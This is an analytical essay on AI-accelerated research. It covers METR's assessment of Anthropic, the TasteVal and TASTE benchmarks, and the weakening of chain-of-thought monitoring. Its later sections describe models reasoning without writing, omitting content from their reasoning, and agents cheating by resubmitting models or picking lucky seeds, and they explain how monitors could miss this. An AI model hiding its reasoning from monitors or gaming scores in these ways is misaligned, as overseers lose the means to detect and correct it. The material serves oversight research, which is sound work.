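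Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might have left the estimate uncertain.

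In August, Anthropic publicly estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the company's risk report was less definite, with a central estimate slightly under two and a remark that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

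Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The statement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate for current models.

### Opus 5.5 and the best human experts

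METR's estimate covers the overall pace of progress, but not which research skills the agents have. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste, which people had often said models lack. It divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two on problems Jaffe and Sherburn chose.

TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting training data, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single GPU and reports the result, and the model then designs the next experiment. Experiments run one at a time, and the model can use up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt on each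 task as the baseline.

The main score is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small or large. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

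In April, Anthropic suggested that agents without good taste could make up for it by running many cheap experiments. TasteVal limits each model to a series of experiments on one GPU, so it can't win by running thousands in parallel. Opus 5.5 still beat the experts, which means that agents may no longer need volume to make up for poor experimental design. Nobody has shown that the same efficiency applies to training runs that cost $100,000 each, but if it did, work that took an expert ten runs would take the agent the equivalent of 4.3, saving more than half a million dollars.

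On four of the tasks, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14, so an expert needed about 14% of the model's computing time to match its final result. Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, had a multiplier of 0.84 across all eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

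The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because recent models reach a good solution much sooner, and once a model beats the expert, its multiplier depends on how soon it matched the expert's result, not on how far it goes beyond it.

Some of the models' weaknesses resemble those of the April agents. In the strongest human runs, people began by measuring how much scores varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress.

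The models' final submissions also contained no component that was new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of them, plus about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. This is little evidence of how models compare with people, however, because the experts' submissions contained nothing new either. Most combined published techniques, as did most of the methods from April.

The models did much better when they had a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the result matches the experience of Arcadia Impact, whose agents were much more useful when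 someone had already decided what to measure.

### The missing measurement for alignment

TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark, comes closer to testing this for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal to the other.

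Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree with the benchmark an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about 5 points, so the model was probably better than guessing but clearly worse than people. The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement could lose points if the researchers share a blind spot. But for now the result gives little reason to let models decide which alignment projects to fund.

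No published study appears to measure how much AI has sped up alignment research as a whole. METR measured progress in capabilities. A few TasteVal tasks resemble alignment work, but Jaffe and Sherburn report only combined results. Anthropic's experiments show that agents can quickly improve particular alignment scores, but not that the whole field is moving faster.

If capabilities advance twice as fast and each advance requires the same amount of alignment research, agents would have to take over at least half of that research for the same number of people to keep pace. Keeping pace will be hard if more than half of the work consists of judgements agents can't yet make, unless companies hire more people or move staff from capabilities to alignment. The amount of alignment research each advance requires is also unknown, and may grow as models become harder to check.

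Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve. Comparing the two speeds could therefore become harder when it matters most.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

People can't read everything that hundreds of agents produce, so they increasingly use another AI to look for problems. This monitor can examine an agent's actions, such as the code it runs, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

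Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only if the agent needs to write it down and doesn't control what the text reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still described the leading models' lack of control as reassuring. By December this limitation had weakened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked the properties that monitors depend on, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

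One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to. It considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

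Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, which means it is less uncertain about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

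Lower perplexity is one of the main things developers want from pretraining, so they can't easily avoid this effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading companies to publish their figures. Wang and colleagues caution that unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model. They still expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

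Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with normal reasoning.

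This is promising, but reasoning can predict an action without giving the motive. For example, an agent might write "submit the same model again" and then do so, without mentioning that the aim is to get a lucky score.

### What a cheating monitor could miss

In Anthropic's August study, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning helped identify cheating in 2.4% of methods. A lower figure in a future study could mean the agents cheat less or the monitor misses more. Suppose agents cheat on 50 of 1,600 methods and the monitor finds 40 cases, a measured rate of 2.5%. If the next generation cheats just as often but writes less about it, the monitor might find only 10, and the measured rate would fall to 0.6%.

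Long research projects offer some protection, because an agent that works for days probably has to write down some of its planning. It has to write code, keep notes and record results. But deciding to cheat can take very little reasoning. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing anything can easily decide, also without writing anything, to make another submission in the hope of getting lucky.

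Some cheating would remain visible. Comparing files can reveal that an agent submitted an unchanged model, and a reviewer can find training data that copies a benchmark's format. It is harder to tell whether an agent misled a monitor deliberately or just described its plan badly, or whether it tried ten random seeds to measure the noise or to find a lucky one. The actions can be identical in these cases, and the written reasoning may be the only direct evidence of the agent's intent.

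Researchers could estimate how much a monitor misses by telling some agents to cheat without writing about it, then counting how many the monitor catches. They would have to repeat the test for every new model, since a monitor that works on one model may fail on the next.

The same uncertainty affects tests of research ability. In TasteVal, an auditor running on Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and logs and found no cheating in the final submissions of the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates of cheating partly to careful prompts and task design. But AISI found that Astra could do the most without writing, so the auditor's finding about Astra is convincing only to the extent that the code and logs would have revealed cheating.
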